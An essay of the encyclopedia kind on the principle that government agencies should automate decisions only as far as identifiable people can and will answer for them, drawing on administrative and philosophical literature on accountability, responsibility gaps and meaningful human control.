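# Automation and responsibility in public administration: the principle that agencies should automate only what people are willing and able to answer for

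## What does the principle say?

Government agencies have used computers to prepare and issue official decisions since the 1960s. Software calculates pensions and taxes, awards student grants and fines speeding drivers, often before any official has looked at the file. The principle that agencies should automate only what people are willing and able to answer for is a proposed limit on this practice. It is a norm of administrative ethics, and it applies to public bodies that make decisions about people under the law. Stated exactly:

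> An agency may automate a task only as far as an identifiable person or body is able to answer for the results and has accepted responsibility for them.

The principle sets two conditions, and the same person or body must meet both. Whoever is to answer for an automated system must be able to do so, which takes knowledge, time, authority and control. They must also be willing, which means accepting responsibility in a way that binds them. A minister does not do this merely by praising a new system at its launch. An agency might employ a programmer who fully understands its benefits system but has promised the public nothing, and a department head who has signed for the system but cannot explain any of its payments. That agency does not meet the conditions unless the two work as one body in which the head can get the programmer's explanation and act on it.

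The principle limits how much agencies should automate, but it gives them no reason to automate up to that limit. A council that could answer for fully automatic parking fines may still have wardens write them. Staying within the limit is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be acceptable. An official can thoroughly understand a discriminatory system, sign for it and defend it in public, so other rules are needed to prevent discrimination.

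An agency that has automated more than its people are willing and able to answer for can automate less, for instance by returning disputed cases to officials. It can also increase what they can answer for by training staff, keeping better records, choosing a program simple enough to explain, and giving somebody the authority to switch it off. The same software may therefore be permissible in one agency and impermissible in another where nobody understands it, so the principle is not just a preference for older methods.

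### Degrees of automation, and discretion

Automated decision-making here means using software to make an official decision or to prepare one that a human then adopts. Including preparation makes the definition broad. Loi and Spielkamp (2021) defend a similarly broad scope in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*. They doubt that "fully automated" is a clear idea, since some human always controls the automation. They also point out that a risk score used only to advise a criminal court may deserve more attention than a program that translates company news without human help.

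Loi and Spielkamp describe automation as delegation, in which a human who can be accountable hands a subordinate task to a machine that follows rules of computation. Ideally, the human sets the goals, the machine does only what serves those goals, and the human understands how relying on the machine affects their own beliefs. Such a person keeps full responsibility for everything the machine does. Loi and Spielkamp think this rarely happens in practice, and the principle can be read as a rule about how far short of the ideal a public agency may fall.

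A typical official task involves gathering facts, assessing them, deciding, and acting on the decision. Software may take over any of these steps, so delegation is a matter of degree. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this happened in the enforcement of Dutch speed limits. Until 1990, a police officer stopped the car, spoke to the driver and chose between a warning and a ticket. If the driver did not pay, a public prosecutor reviewed the case, and then a judge. Under the system introduced in 1990, a camera photographs the licence plate, police clerks pass on the data, and the computers of a central collection agency use it to issue fines. A prosecutor sees the case only if the driver appeals.

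An agency that moves from full to partial automation does not necessarily make its decisions safer or bring them under anyone's control, and it may do the opposite. Bovens and Zouridis cite research on expert systems by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where the software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where its support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily.

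Discretion is an official's legal freedom to choose between outcomes in an individual case. The Dutch officer at the roadside had wide discretion, but under the new law a driver who exceeded the limit by 15 kilometres an hour owed a fixed sum, whatever the circumstances. Bovens and Zouridis observe that laws with this if/then structure are easy to translate into code, unlike laws that only list the interests an official must weigh.

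Decisions fixed by rule are also easier to answer for, since anybody who has the rule and the facts can work out the result again by hand. But automation often removes discretion, because an agency that automates one step of a process has to standardise the steps before it. Dutch drivers could once get a fine reduced by showing that a traffic sign had been missing, until the 1990 system removed that possibility. An agency is still answerable for such a system even if the computer only applies the law, because somebody chose a law and a procedure that make no allowance for a missing sign.

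### Four senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" has at least four meanings in this debate, and another of Bovens and Zouridis's cases illustrates the differences. Dutch officials once awarded student grants on their own judgement of each applicant. By the early 1980s they were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they only pressed a button to accept or reject the computer's proposal. Suppose a student then received the wrong amount.

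- **Cause.** The official's keypress helped to bring the error about. So did the programmer's work, and perhaps a badly printed form. In this sense even an object can be responsible.
- **Duty in advance.** The official held the task of assessing the application, and held it before anything went wrong.
- **Answerability afterwards.** Somebody has to explain the decision to the student. The official could say little more than that the computer had proposed it.
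- **Liability to blame or sanction.** A superior might discipline the official for a programmer's mistake. Or the agency might pay compensation without finding anyone at fault.

The principle is mainly about answerability. Willingness means taking on the duty beforehand, and ability means being in a position to give a real answer later. Causing the outcome is not enough, and neither is liability: an agency that pays every claimant who complains, but cannot tell any of them why the error happened, has bought insurance. An official who will lose their job over a system they cannot understand does not satisfy the principle either. (Where a system does harm and nobody meets the conditions for being responsible, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap; "meaningful human control" is their usual name for the kind of control that would prevent one.)

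Accountability combines several of these senses and adds a second party, to whom the person is accountable. Loi and Spielkamp define it by three elements: responsibility for actions and choices, answerability, and exposure to sanctions. They find less agreement on the third element, and they interpret sanctions broadly enough to include moral blame. Answerability, in their account, requires one party to have the "capacity and willingness" to reveal the reasons behind a decision and the other to have a right to hear them.

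Loi and Spielkamp's main example is a public servant who ranks job applicants with rating software. She was poorly trained, has little time, and does not know that the software is unsuited to this post. When asked for her reasons, she honestly says that the ranking looked like the fairest and most accurate method available to her. No reasonable listener should be satisfied with that answer, and Loi and Spielkamp add that blaming her would not produce accountability either. The ability condition exists for people in her position. The example also shows why "identifiable" is too weak if it means only that there is a name on the letter. The rejected candidate may have a right to an explanation from her but not from the manager who pressed her to use the software or the firm that designed it.

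### From Weber's office to the system designers

The idea that official decisions should not depend on the official is much older than the computer. Max Weber, the German sociologist whose account of bureaucracy appeared in the early 1920s, described an office that works by hierarchy, fixed areas of authority and impersonal procedure, and compared it with a machine. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) restates how such an office assigns responsibility. The ideal civil servant carries out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions", and in return bears little or no blame for the result if they kept to the rules. Responsibility passes up the hierarchy to elected politicians. Schmitz and Bryson stress that this arrangement depends on people who respond to rewards and penalties. Weber's office combined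 impersonal decisions with a chain of people who answered for them, and automation can weaken that chain even as it makes the decisions fully impersonal.

Niklas Luhmann, a sociologist who had been an administrative official, saw the first of these effects very early. Luhmann (1966), in *Recht und Automation in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* ("Law and Automation in Public Administration"), began with the practical question of whether data processing paid for itself and ended with a general study that includes a chapter on the responsibility of officials. Near the start, he claims that automation never makes administration simpler overall. An agency simplifies the single decision but makes the system more complicated. This complicates the question of who can answer, since the individual steps become easy to check while the whole becomes harder to grasp.

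Luhmann also gave a lecture on the same subject, reprinted in his *Reform und Beratung* (2020). The Niklas Luhmann-Archiv's *NL Erstausgabenverzeichnis*, a list of his first editions, dates it to 1966. In the lecture he saw no ethical or philosophical objection to automating rule-bound administration. His main argument was that modern administration already neutralises the person, since it should not matter who decides as long as the decision follows general rules correctly. He also described a division of labour that fits the principle well. When a case might call for discretion, some programs of the time stopped or printed it out separately. An official supplied the missing judgement, and the machine issued the notice on its next run.

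But the lecture also contains the principle's opposite. Public accounting had traditionally relied on different people to order a payment and to carry it out, so that each checked the other. Luhmann expected agencies to shift their trust from the reliable individual to a complex system, protected by measures such as sealing the machines. No central point could take full responsibility for that system, and he presented this shift as a necessary change of outlook. A defender of the principle has to reject Luhmann's view or show that a body whose members each answer for a part can answer for the whole. The words "or body" allow the second option, though the body would need more than a list of members.

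Two of his other remarks support the principle, whatever he concluded from them himself. He found it worrying that pension insurers had automated so thoroughly that their staff could no longer do the calculations without the machines. This means that the limit on what an agency should automate can fall even when nobody has changed the system. He also warned that automation tends to come about without anyone deciding on it, and compared it with road deaths. No chancellor, he said, would order the killing of 12,000 to 14,000 people a year so that the rest could drive, yet the country accepted those deaths because nobody ever had to decide the question. His warning is a good reason to require explicit acceptance of responsibility for automation.

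Another reason to base the limit on people rather than on the weaknesses of machines is that machines improve. *Luhmann, on Algorithms, in 1966* (2023) quotes a passage from the book in which Luhmann predicts that whenever the advocates of human judgement state precisely what humans do better, they provide the basis for a program that does the same. A rule against automating whatever computers do badly would therefore cover fewer tasks with each new generation of software. The principle would not narrow in this way, because better software does not by itself give anyone the authority to correct it or the duty to explain it.

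In 2002 Bovens and Zouridis described three stages in how automation changed officials' work. In the "street-level bureaucracy", a term they take from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, caseworkers meet citizens and use their discretion. In the "screen-level" stage, staff enter data and the computer produces most decisions. In the "system-level" stage, the computer handles routine cases without human involvement, and the organisation consists of designers, managers, and help-desk and legal staff who deal with complaints. The student grant office went through all three stages in about thirty years without an explicit debate on whether it should.

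Discretion moved to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who turn statutes into decision trees, and who have to settle what a vague term means for everyone at once. They built their reading of the travel-expenses rules into the student finance system, and the administrative court rejected that reading. Bovens and Zouridis ask to whom such people are accountable. Their answer creates a difficulty for the principle, because they hold that in a large welfare state accountability "is no longer feasible in each concrete case". They propose instead that parliament review how agencies put laws into code, that the public have access to the decision trees, and that hardship clauses protect people whom the rules treat absurdly.

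A defensible reading of the principle requires somebody to answer for the system as a whole, including the choices built into it, and to be able to explain and correct an individual result when a citizen contests it. Requiring an official to take responsibility for every result before it is issued would be too strict to be useful, because it would forbid automatic speeding fines and probably most of modern tax administration. Bovens and Zouridis's remedies would help agencies meet the looser requirement. Their evidence comes from two Dutch agencies that handle masses of similar legal decisions, and they leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way.

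### Which texts come closest

The wording of the principle is reconstructed from ideas that different writers have stated separately. An earlier author may have stated the whole principle in one sentence, but the argument does not depend on who stated it first.

Schmitz and Bryson come closest to the principle in substance. They allow AI into a bureaucracy on three conditions: the agency keeps clear and just human lines of accountability; the people whose work the system supports can verify that it functions correctly; and the system does not impair the agency's legitimacy or its "stewardship", meaning its long-term capacity to serve the public good. The first condition matches the principle's requirement of an identifiable person. The second covers part of the requirement that this person be able to answer for the system, though someone may be able to confirm that a system works and still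 lack the power to stop it. The third goes beyond the principle. None of the conditions expressly requires the accountable person to have consented to that role, although one could argue that a "just" line of accountability implies it.

Loi and Spielkamp's phrase "capacity and willingness" comes closest to the wording of the principle, but it is part of a definition of accountability, which does not tell an agency where to stop automating. Deriving a limit from that definition requires the further premise that a public agency owes accountability to the people it decides about and may not give it up for speed or savings. Given that premise, the agency must stop delegating to software at the point where either the capacity or the willingness is lacking.

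## Why should responsibility limit automation in government?

Public agencies give up many good things for speed and savings, and it is not obvious why accountability should be an exception. There are four arguments that it should be, but some prove more than others. The principle limits how much an agency may automate, which goes further than a duty to name someone responsible. A ministry could meet that duty quickly by appointing an "owner" for each program, then automate as much as before. An argument therefore supports the limit only if it shows that accountability requires something that appointing an owner cannot provide.

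### Delegated power

Officials have no power of their own, and the argument from delegation starts from this fact. In Schmitz and Bryson's version, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Citizens lend power to agencies so that the agencies will pursue the goals that elected representatives set.
2. An agency uses this power legitimately only if everyone who exercises it answers to those representatives, directly or through other people.
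3. Software cannot answer to anyone.
4. So whenever software contributes to a decision, some person in the chain must answer for it.

The chain of responsibility has to include suppliers and consultants as well as civil servants. Lazar (2022) similarly argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that an agency should be able to show who made a decision and who authorised that person, all the way back to the people as a whole. He worries about subcontractors who adapt the law without authority while turning it into code.

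On its own, this conclusion requires only that someone be named as responsible. The limit on automation comes from Schmitz and Bryson's framework of three conditions. For accountability to be just, the person held accountable must have room to decide as well as something to lose. Someone who only has something to lose is a "moral crumple zone", the researcher M. C. Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little power to control. The verification condition has a similar purpose, because nobody can fairly take credit or blame for results they cannot check. Naming someone as responsible does not give them room to decide or the ability to check results.

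Schmitz and Bryson think agencies will rarely reach this limit. They argue that people can check that a system works without understanding its mechanism, as long as laws and decisions are in a form people can read. They reject calls to keep AI out of bureaucracies, and their framework mostly excludes badly designed systems rather than whole kinds of task. This seems too optimistic. Their example is a program that highlights the disputed points in two documents, which anyone can check by reading both. Lazar describes a harder case, in which a program predicts that a defendant will be rearrested if released and the judge therefore keeps him in custody. People can read this prediction, but they can't find out whether it was right, because the defendant was not released.

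Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka for the condition about stewardship. Officials have different moral outlooks, so they correct one another, and some question instructions or blow the whistle. An agency that replaces many of them with one system loses some of this variety and may become less able to resist an extremist government. This is a good reason to limit automation, but a ministry whose head fully answers for every system could still employ too few people who might object.

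### Self-government

Most defences of accountability appeal to its effects, namely that officials behave better when they expect questions and that outsiders notice faults. Loi and Spielkamp consider such defences vulnerable, because evidence that transparency improves results may be hard to find and the public follows only a few cases. They also argue, without relying on effects, that in a democracy the governed have a right to control those who govern, which includes a right to hear their reasons, and that some kinds of automation leave officials unable to give those reasons. They conclude that a government has a duty to make its systems accountable, however good their results are.

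Loi and Spielkamp give the example of a company that supplies software for high-stakes public decisions. The officials who use it do not understand its logic. The company's chief executive is a more sensitive social thinker than anyone in the government, and she has built in sounder principles than the administration asked for. This leaves the community better off, but they call the arrangement a benign form of technocracy and deny that it is self-government. The chief executive could explain the system fully, but she owes the public no explanation and voters cannot remove her. Naming an official as responsible would not help, since the official could not explain the system. The argument therefore supports a limit on automation, under which the agency should not use the software until someone who answers to the public can also explain it.

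An analogy from Lazar suggests that citizens become less self-determining when their government adopts software that nobody in government will understand, even if parliament openly votes for it knowing this. In the analogy, a person who follows their horoscope in every decision and, by luck, does very well is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Lazar thinks the same is true of a community. He claims only that such a community is *less* self-determining, since nobody understands all the forces that shape their life. On his view, a good enough end could sometimes justify the loss, so this limit on automation is not absolute.

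Loi and Spielkamp concede that some readers will doubt the duty if the public lacks the interest or skill to use its right. Lack of interest is a weak objection, because people keep the right to vote in elections they ignore. Lack of skill is more serious, and auditing is the best answer to it. A legislature can entitle an auditor to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers, and the courts can punish both the auditor and the agency. Loi and Spielkamp admit that comparable arrangements in finance often fail, "sometimes spectacularly". Good auditing lets an agency use systems that most citizens could not follow, but there is still a limit, because an auditor cannot get an explanation of a system if nobody can explain it.

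### Reasons for coercion

A person who cannot get a loan from one bank can try another. A person who loses a state benefit has no second state to apply to, and if the office wants money back it can use the law to collect it. This suggests another argument:

1. People cannot escape an agency's decisions by going elsewhere, and the state enforces those decisions.
2. Whoever holds such power over people owes them reasons for using it.
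3. A machine's output can serve as a reason only if somebody able and willing to vouch for it does so.
4. So an agency may not act against a person on the strength of an output that nobody will vouch for.

A company can sometimes reply that its customers agreed to its terms, but an agency cannot use this excuse with people who have no way to escape its power. Lazar holds that consent justifies power only where people have a reasonable alternative, although he makes the point about digital platforms, which he thinks also govern their users. He bases his own case for explanation on what he calls the publicity requirement, rather than on the lack of an exit. Under this requirement, reasonably competent citizens must be able to determine whether the right people are governing them in the right way.

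Lazar imagines a town that selects 100 special litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record of it. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The constable was selected but cannot prove it. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority. An agency is in a similar position if it cannot show how its software reaches decisions or who approved the rules in it.

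Lazar thinks that agencies owe explanations mainly to the political community. On this view, they need not explain every decision as long as they could do so on request, and explaining the whole decision system is often enough. By contrast, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe the person affected duties of consideration, which concern both what decision-makers know and what they do, and that automated systems sometimes violate these duties. A ministry might explain its system very well to a parliamentary committee and still be unable to tell someone why she lost her benefit. The principle requires agencies to answer to both the political community and the person affected.

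Sparrow and Flenady (2025) defend the premise about vouching in *The Testimony Gap*. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something is an action that commits the speaker to defending the claim and behaving accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and flee, has not really claimed that it is. A parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" may be right every time, but it works only as a measuring instrument, and nobody can ask it to justify itself. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawk. They become reasons when a person vouches for them and so becomes answerable for them.

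They also warn against simply making somebody responsible for a machine's accuracy when that person is unwilling or unable to vouch for it. Willingness and ability are the principle's two conditions, and no other argument here supports the willingness condition so directly. However, the argument is about machines and belief in general, and it applies to government in particular only because the state owes people reasons.

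One objection is that an accurate program is useful evidence whether or not anyone vouches for it. Brandom allows that a listener can infer from a reliable parrot that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady accept this but hold that the listener is then responsible for the inference. They also accept that a machine's record may be enough, without an explanation of how it works, if an observer with a history of sound judgement attests to that record. The principle therefore permits more automation than it first appears to, but how much depends on the use. For example, if police arrest members of a vulnerable and historically over-policed minority because of a program's predictions, expert confirmation that the program is reliable does not by itself show that the arrests are justified.

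Generative AI complicates the idea that the state owes people reasons for its decisions, since it can write reasons in any quantity. In AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an essay on an Australian public law site, Pasquale describes how such tools could give overworked decision-makers both a recommendation and a justification to rubber-stamp. He asks whether thinking is a duty that an official may not delegate. AUSPUBLAW's *Combatting the Code book forum* (2025), which includes a reply to Pasquale, calls reasons without human reason-givers a "simulacrum of accountability". The duty to give reasons limits automation only because an official must be prepared to defend them.

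### Learning from mistakes

The last argument is that institutions correct their errors only if somebody in them is exposed to the consequences. Software is not exposed to consequences in the way that matters, so on this view an agency that wants to keep learning must leave a person exposed to them. Schmitz and Bryson stress that officials respond to penalties. If software responded in the same way, a program could take a person's place in the chain of accountability.

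Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, come closest to allowing this. They count something as an agent if, at a chosen level of description, it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules that govern how its state changes. In their account, an agent is morally good if all its actions respect a set threshold and evil if any of them violates it. It doesn't need free will, mental states or responsibility, and organisations can qualify too. According to Schmitz and Bryson, Floridi and Sanders also propose sanctioning programs that misbehave by modifying them, moving them to a disconnected part of cyberspace, or deleting them.

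Schmitz and Bryson compare these sanctions to swatting flies. Punishment works on people because they cannot switch off their aversion to it. A programmer can make software respond to penalties, but an operator or an intruder can just as easily remove the response or wipe the memory of the penalty. They add that even a system with motives nobody could alter would be a poor component of a bureaucracy, partly because digital systems can grow and change faster than any colleague could.

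The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Floridi and Sanders deliberately separate morality from responsibility, and on their account people still have to do the monitoring and deleting. Schmitz and Bryson worry more about an "ethics sink", where people wrongly treat a machine as responsible and so fail to notice that no human is.

Sparrow and Flenady have a different reason for denying that machines can be responsible. They argue that we hold someone responsible only if we can imagine them feeling remorse. We recognise remorse in faces, voices and bodies, so we could not tell whether a machine that looked like a filing cabinet was sorry. They admit that this argument is controversial, and their case about vouching does not depend on it. A sufficiently lifelike robot would make the argument about remorse harder to defend, but Schmitz and Bryson's point about editing would still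 apply.

*Mensch und Maschine* (2023), a statement by Germany's national ethics council, the Deutscher Ethikrat, also denies that software can take responsibility. It recommends using AI only to support decisions, never to replace them, so that responsibility does not become diffuse. That distinction is a doubtful limit on automation. The Dutch officials who pressed a button to accept the student grants a computer proposed were formally only receiving support, yet they could answer for very little.

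The argument from learning supports the ceiling least of the four. Engineers can learn from error logs and repair a program without anybody losing their job. The agency needs someone with the motive and the power to fix the system, but one well-placed manager might be enough even for an enormous system. Punishing a clerk for errors she cannot correct may even do harm, because it gives her a reason to hide them. The argument therefore supports the ability condition but leaves open how much an agency may automate. It is also a claim about effects, so evidence could overturn it.

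### Are human offices any easier to hold to account?

Government was opaque long before it had computers. Officials may rationalise their decisions afterwards, and so many people can handle a file that nobody seems to be at fault. Schmitz and Bryson raise this point themselves, and Loi and Spielkamp agree that many systems without computers create the same problems. So it may seem unfair to hold software to a higher standard.

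Lazar replies that the explanations he has in mind do not require access to anyone's private thoughts. An agency can show what procedure it followed, what evidence it used, what rationale it gave, whether it treated like cases alike, and whether the people who decided had the authority to do so. A human office can do all of this, and in principle so can an automated one. Obscure inner workings are therefore not enough reason to object to software, and agencies should compare a new system with the actual office it would replace. If that office kept poor records, automation may make decisions easier to answer for and, as its defenders argue, fairer.

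But the comparison does not refute the arguments for a limit. An office in which nobody can answer for a decision fails by the same standard, and its failure does not justify installing software that fails too. Unlike with software, a court or a committee can question an official and penalise her, and once she has given a reason, she has some motive to keep to it in the next case. Software also concentrates power more than a clerk's job does, since a clerk can misjudge only the files she handles. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that informs pre-trial detention decisions in the United States. The chief executive of the company that owns it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness.

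Bureaucracies diffuse blame partly on purpose. In Weber's model of bureaucracy, obedient officials are spared blame and responsibility passes up to elected politicians. Schmitz and Bryson call that last step a useful fiction. It is useful only if a minister can find out what happened and order a change. An agency can include software in this arrangement on the same terms, but if the minister can neither get answers about the system nor have it changed, the arrangement no longer excuses the officials who rely on it.

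## What must a person be able to do to be responsible for an automated decision?

A minister needs information and the power to order changes, and these resemble the conditions for responsibility in general. Since Aristotle, philosophers have excused people who could not help what they did or who did not know what they were doing. On this view, a person is responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and knew the facts that mattered. The ability condition also requires time and authority, because a competent official may know the facts but lack the time to use them or the power to act on them.

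Suppose a woman receives housing benefit as a single person. The agency's software compares her address with payroll records, finds that a man with a job also lives there, and stops her payments because couples must declare both incomes. But the man is her brother, whose income does not count under the rules. Who could be responsible for this decision, and what would they have to be able to do?

### Control and knowledge

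Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn deprive people of control and knowledge. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user. The manual describes what the machine will do, so the user can decide how to use it, and the user accepts responsibility for the result by switching it on. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode.

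Matthias imagines an office tower lift that keeps learning from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's method leads to short waiting times overall. But the manufacturer could not have predicted this particular wait, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible, and he calls this a responsibility gap.

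How much control people lose depends on the technique. A traditional expert system stores its knowledge as explicit rules, which a programmer can read and correct. A neural network stores it as many numerical weights, so people can find out what the network has learned only by giving it test cases and observing the results. A system that learns by trial and error while in use is even harder to check. It has to make mistakes to improve, and because it keeps changing, earlier test results may no longer apply.

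Matthias considers two ways of closing the responsibility gap and rejects both. The first is to have a human expert check every result. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. If an expert were available to check its diagnoses, nobody would need the program. The second is a statistical guarantee. He says that even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, errors are still possible, so the guarantee does not establish who is responsible for them.

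Matthias's argument affects government less than it may seem to. An agency can stop a system from learning once it is in use, then test that version. Matthias also holds that we can't realistically do without learning machines, because we need them for tasks such as planetary exploration and medical diagnosis. But officials can decide who qualifies for housing benefit without one. Under the principle, agencies would do without learning machines, at least for tasks like this one.

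Even when someone is responsible, that person can be hard to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it becomes to ascribe responsibility when something goes wrong. An agency can reduce this difficulty by keeping better records, but records would not help if Matthias is right, because there would be no responsible person to find.

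### Meaningful human control

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published an influential account of the control that responsibility requires. They took the term "meaningful human control" from the political debate about autonomous weapons, where many people demanded such control but did not agree on what it was. Their account extends John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of everyday responsibility, which holds people responsible for an action if it results from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that they have accepted as their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to help a person in the street but be unable to go outside. They have an excuse, because their way of deciding does not respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory to whole systems of people and machines, and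 derive two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system's behaviour varies with the relevant human reasons. To check this, we have to ask what the system would do if the facts were different. In the housing case, the relevant reason is that couples share their income. The software would track this reason if it stopped the benefit when the woman lived with a partner and continued it when she lived with her brother. Instead, it stops the benefit in both cases. It may still have an excellent record if most men who live with claimants are their partners. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow, because most of the wolves had been photographed in it. The program would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

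The account requires a system to track human reasons but does not settle whose. A ministry that wants to save money might be content with software that stops payments on weak evidence, and that software would track the ministry's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence in discussing a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The attack is unlawful but under her control, which is why she is culpable. An agency has less freedom to choose, because its officials hold power only for the purposes the law sets. Its systems should therefore track the reasons in the statute, even if the ministry would prefer others.

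Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. For example, the analyst who wrote the address check might know that it cannot distinguish brothers from partners, but assume that caseworkers look into this. The caseworker might know that people will hold her responsible for stopping the benefit, but assume that the software has established that the man is a partner. Both are conscientious, but neither meets the condition. The program can be very simple and need not learn anything, so responsibility gaps can arise even without the learning machines that worried Matthias.

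Tracing can also lead back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when the accident happens, but is responsible because they chose to drink. Likewise, a manager who bought the benefit software without asking how it recognises couples cannot plead ignorance if she could have asked. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers have a duty to make such enquiries possible. They want tracing to help prevent harm as well as identify someone to blame, because a person who understands both the system and their own role has the means and the motive to prevent it.

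Neither condition requires a human to take part in the decision. A fully automatic speeding fine could satisfy both, while an official who approves every case by pressing a button may satisfy neither. The account differs from the principle in that tracing requires a single individual, whereas the principle also allows a body to be responsible. The phrase "in a position to understand" narrows this difference. A department head who can summon the analyst and follow his explanation probably qualifies, but one who would have to take the explanation on trust does not.

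### How delegation fails

Loi and Spielkamp describe three ways people who delegate work to software fall short of this kind of control. They call one distributed responsibility. The caseworker relies on the address check because her manager sets high targets, the agency gives her little training and the supplier's instructions are vague. All of them contributed to the mistake about the brother, so it is hard to say who should answer for it or be punished.

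In induced acceptance, people have no good alternative and so rely on software that serves somebody else's goals. Loi and Spielkamp's example is a woman who uses a social network because all her friends do. The network's designers want her to look at the screen for as long as possible, although she would be happier going out with her friends. A caseworker is in a similar position if the supplier has designed the benefit software to recover as much money as possible and the agency has abolished every other way of processing a claim.

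Acceptance through ignorance means that people rely on software they do not understand. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a man who has never found a partner because his idea of a perfect one is so misguided. He joins a dating app and signs a consent form without realising that he has agreed to an experiment. The app gives him the worst match its algorithm can find, and they become a couple. He got what he wanted without having meaningful control over how it happened. Acceptance through ignorance also includes automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

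Distributed responsibility makes it difficult to identify the people responsible. Induced and ignorant acceptance can leave the caseworker, like the public servant who ranked job applicants, with an honest but poor answer. Agencies often respond by training their staff. Training can reduce ignorance, but the agency needs to change its procedure to give the caseworker another way to process a claim, and change its contract to oblige the supplier to provide explanations.

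### Authority, ability and time

Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who work on highly automated vehicles, have proposed a rule that is useful here. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. In symbols:

$$\text{responsibility} \leq \text{authority} \leq \text{ability}$$

Authority is what a person is allowed to do. Ability includes resources as well as skill, so an expert without enough time lacks ability in this sense. A person who has authority and ability must also act to have control.

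The rule can be demanding. Suppose the caseworker works seven hours a day and the software sends her 210 proposed decisions in that time, which leaves two minutes for each. If checking whether a man is a claimant's partner takes twenty minutes, she can check 21 cases, a tenth of the total. The agency may give her formal authority over all 210, but it cannot fairly hold her responsible for checking more than 21. It can give her fewer cases, hire more staff, or make somebody else responsible for the decision to leave the rest unchecked.

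The rule sets an upper limit on responsibility, but people cannot avoid responsibility by leaving it out of their job descriptions. Flemisch and colleagues observe that having enough ability and authority can create a duty, as it does for a bystander who could easily help somebody in danger. A manager who knows about the brother and could correct the software cannot defend herself by saying it was not her task.

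They also distinguish the authority to exercise control from the authority to change who has it. The caseworker may be allowed to reverse a single decision, but somebody else has to be able to take all shared-address cases away from the software and return them to officials. If only the supplier or another ministry can do this, the head of the agency lacks the authority to answer for the system. The rule comes from work on vehicles, where engineers can describe fairly clearly how a driver and a machine share the steering. It is harder to say how much control an official has over a benefit decision, so the rule is better for detecting an obvious mismatch than for measuring a small one.

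### Is it enough to check the results?

Perhaps officials can control software without understanding how it works, by watching what it does. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) uses the history of horse riding to show how people can control something with an intelligence of its own. People have ridden horses for about 5,000 years, most of that time with no idea how a horse's brain works. Riders depended on reins, training and trust, and knew that even a trained horse was never entirely predictable.

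Officials can read some results that they cannot verify, so Schmitz and Bryson go too far when they call this kind of checking "always feasible" in a bureaucracy. They infer this from laws and decisions being readable.

How to check a result depends largely on what kind it is. An official can check a pension payment by repeating the calculation. She can check the decision about the housing benefit by asking the woman who the man is, although this takes time. She doesn't need to know how the software works to correct the mistake in either case.

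Predictions are harder to check. Say an agency scores 10,000 claimants for risk of fraud, investigates the 500 with the highest scores, and finds that 200 of them, or 40%, made false claims. Because it has not investigated the other 9,500, it cannot tell how many false claims the software missed, or whether investigating people at random would have worked just as well. It could find out, without understanding how the software works, by also investigating a random sample of the others. If it examined 300 of them and found 12 false claims, or 4%, investigating the highest scorers would be ten times as productive as investigating the rest at random.

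Of the 500 people investigated, 300 had made no false claim, and officials could not tell which ones from the score alone. The agency can defend using the software to decide whom to investigate, since the investigation will clear most of the innocent, but it cannot defend using the score to stop payments. Matthias was too dismissive of statistics, because an official can reasonably take responsibility for an error rate that she knows and has good reason to accept. But he was right that she cannot answer a person who suffers an error by citing the error rate.

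The method fails when the decision prevents anyone from observing the result, as when a court detains a defendant because of a prediction. To get a random sample, the court would have to release some people it considers dangerous. Researchers can study defendants who were released for other reasons, but they may differ from those who were detained. Some decisions have no observable correct answer, such as whether a family's hardship is serious enough to justify an exception. An official can still examine the reasons for such a decision, but only if she knows what the software took into account.

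Even when officials can check the results, they may miss a fault that appears only when circumstances change. The program that looked for snow would pass every test in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. The benefit software might work well for years and then start to fail when rents rise and more adults move in with their siblings. Someone who knows that it relies on shared addresses can test it on siblings before that happens. A responsible person who can check the results doesn't need to know the mechanism in detail, but should at least know which facts the system relies on and when relying on them might lead to wrong decisions.

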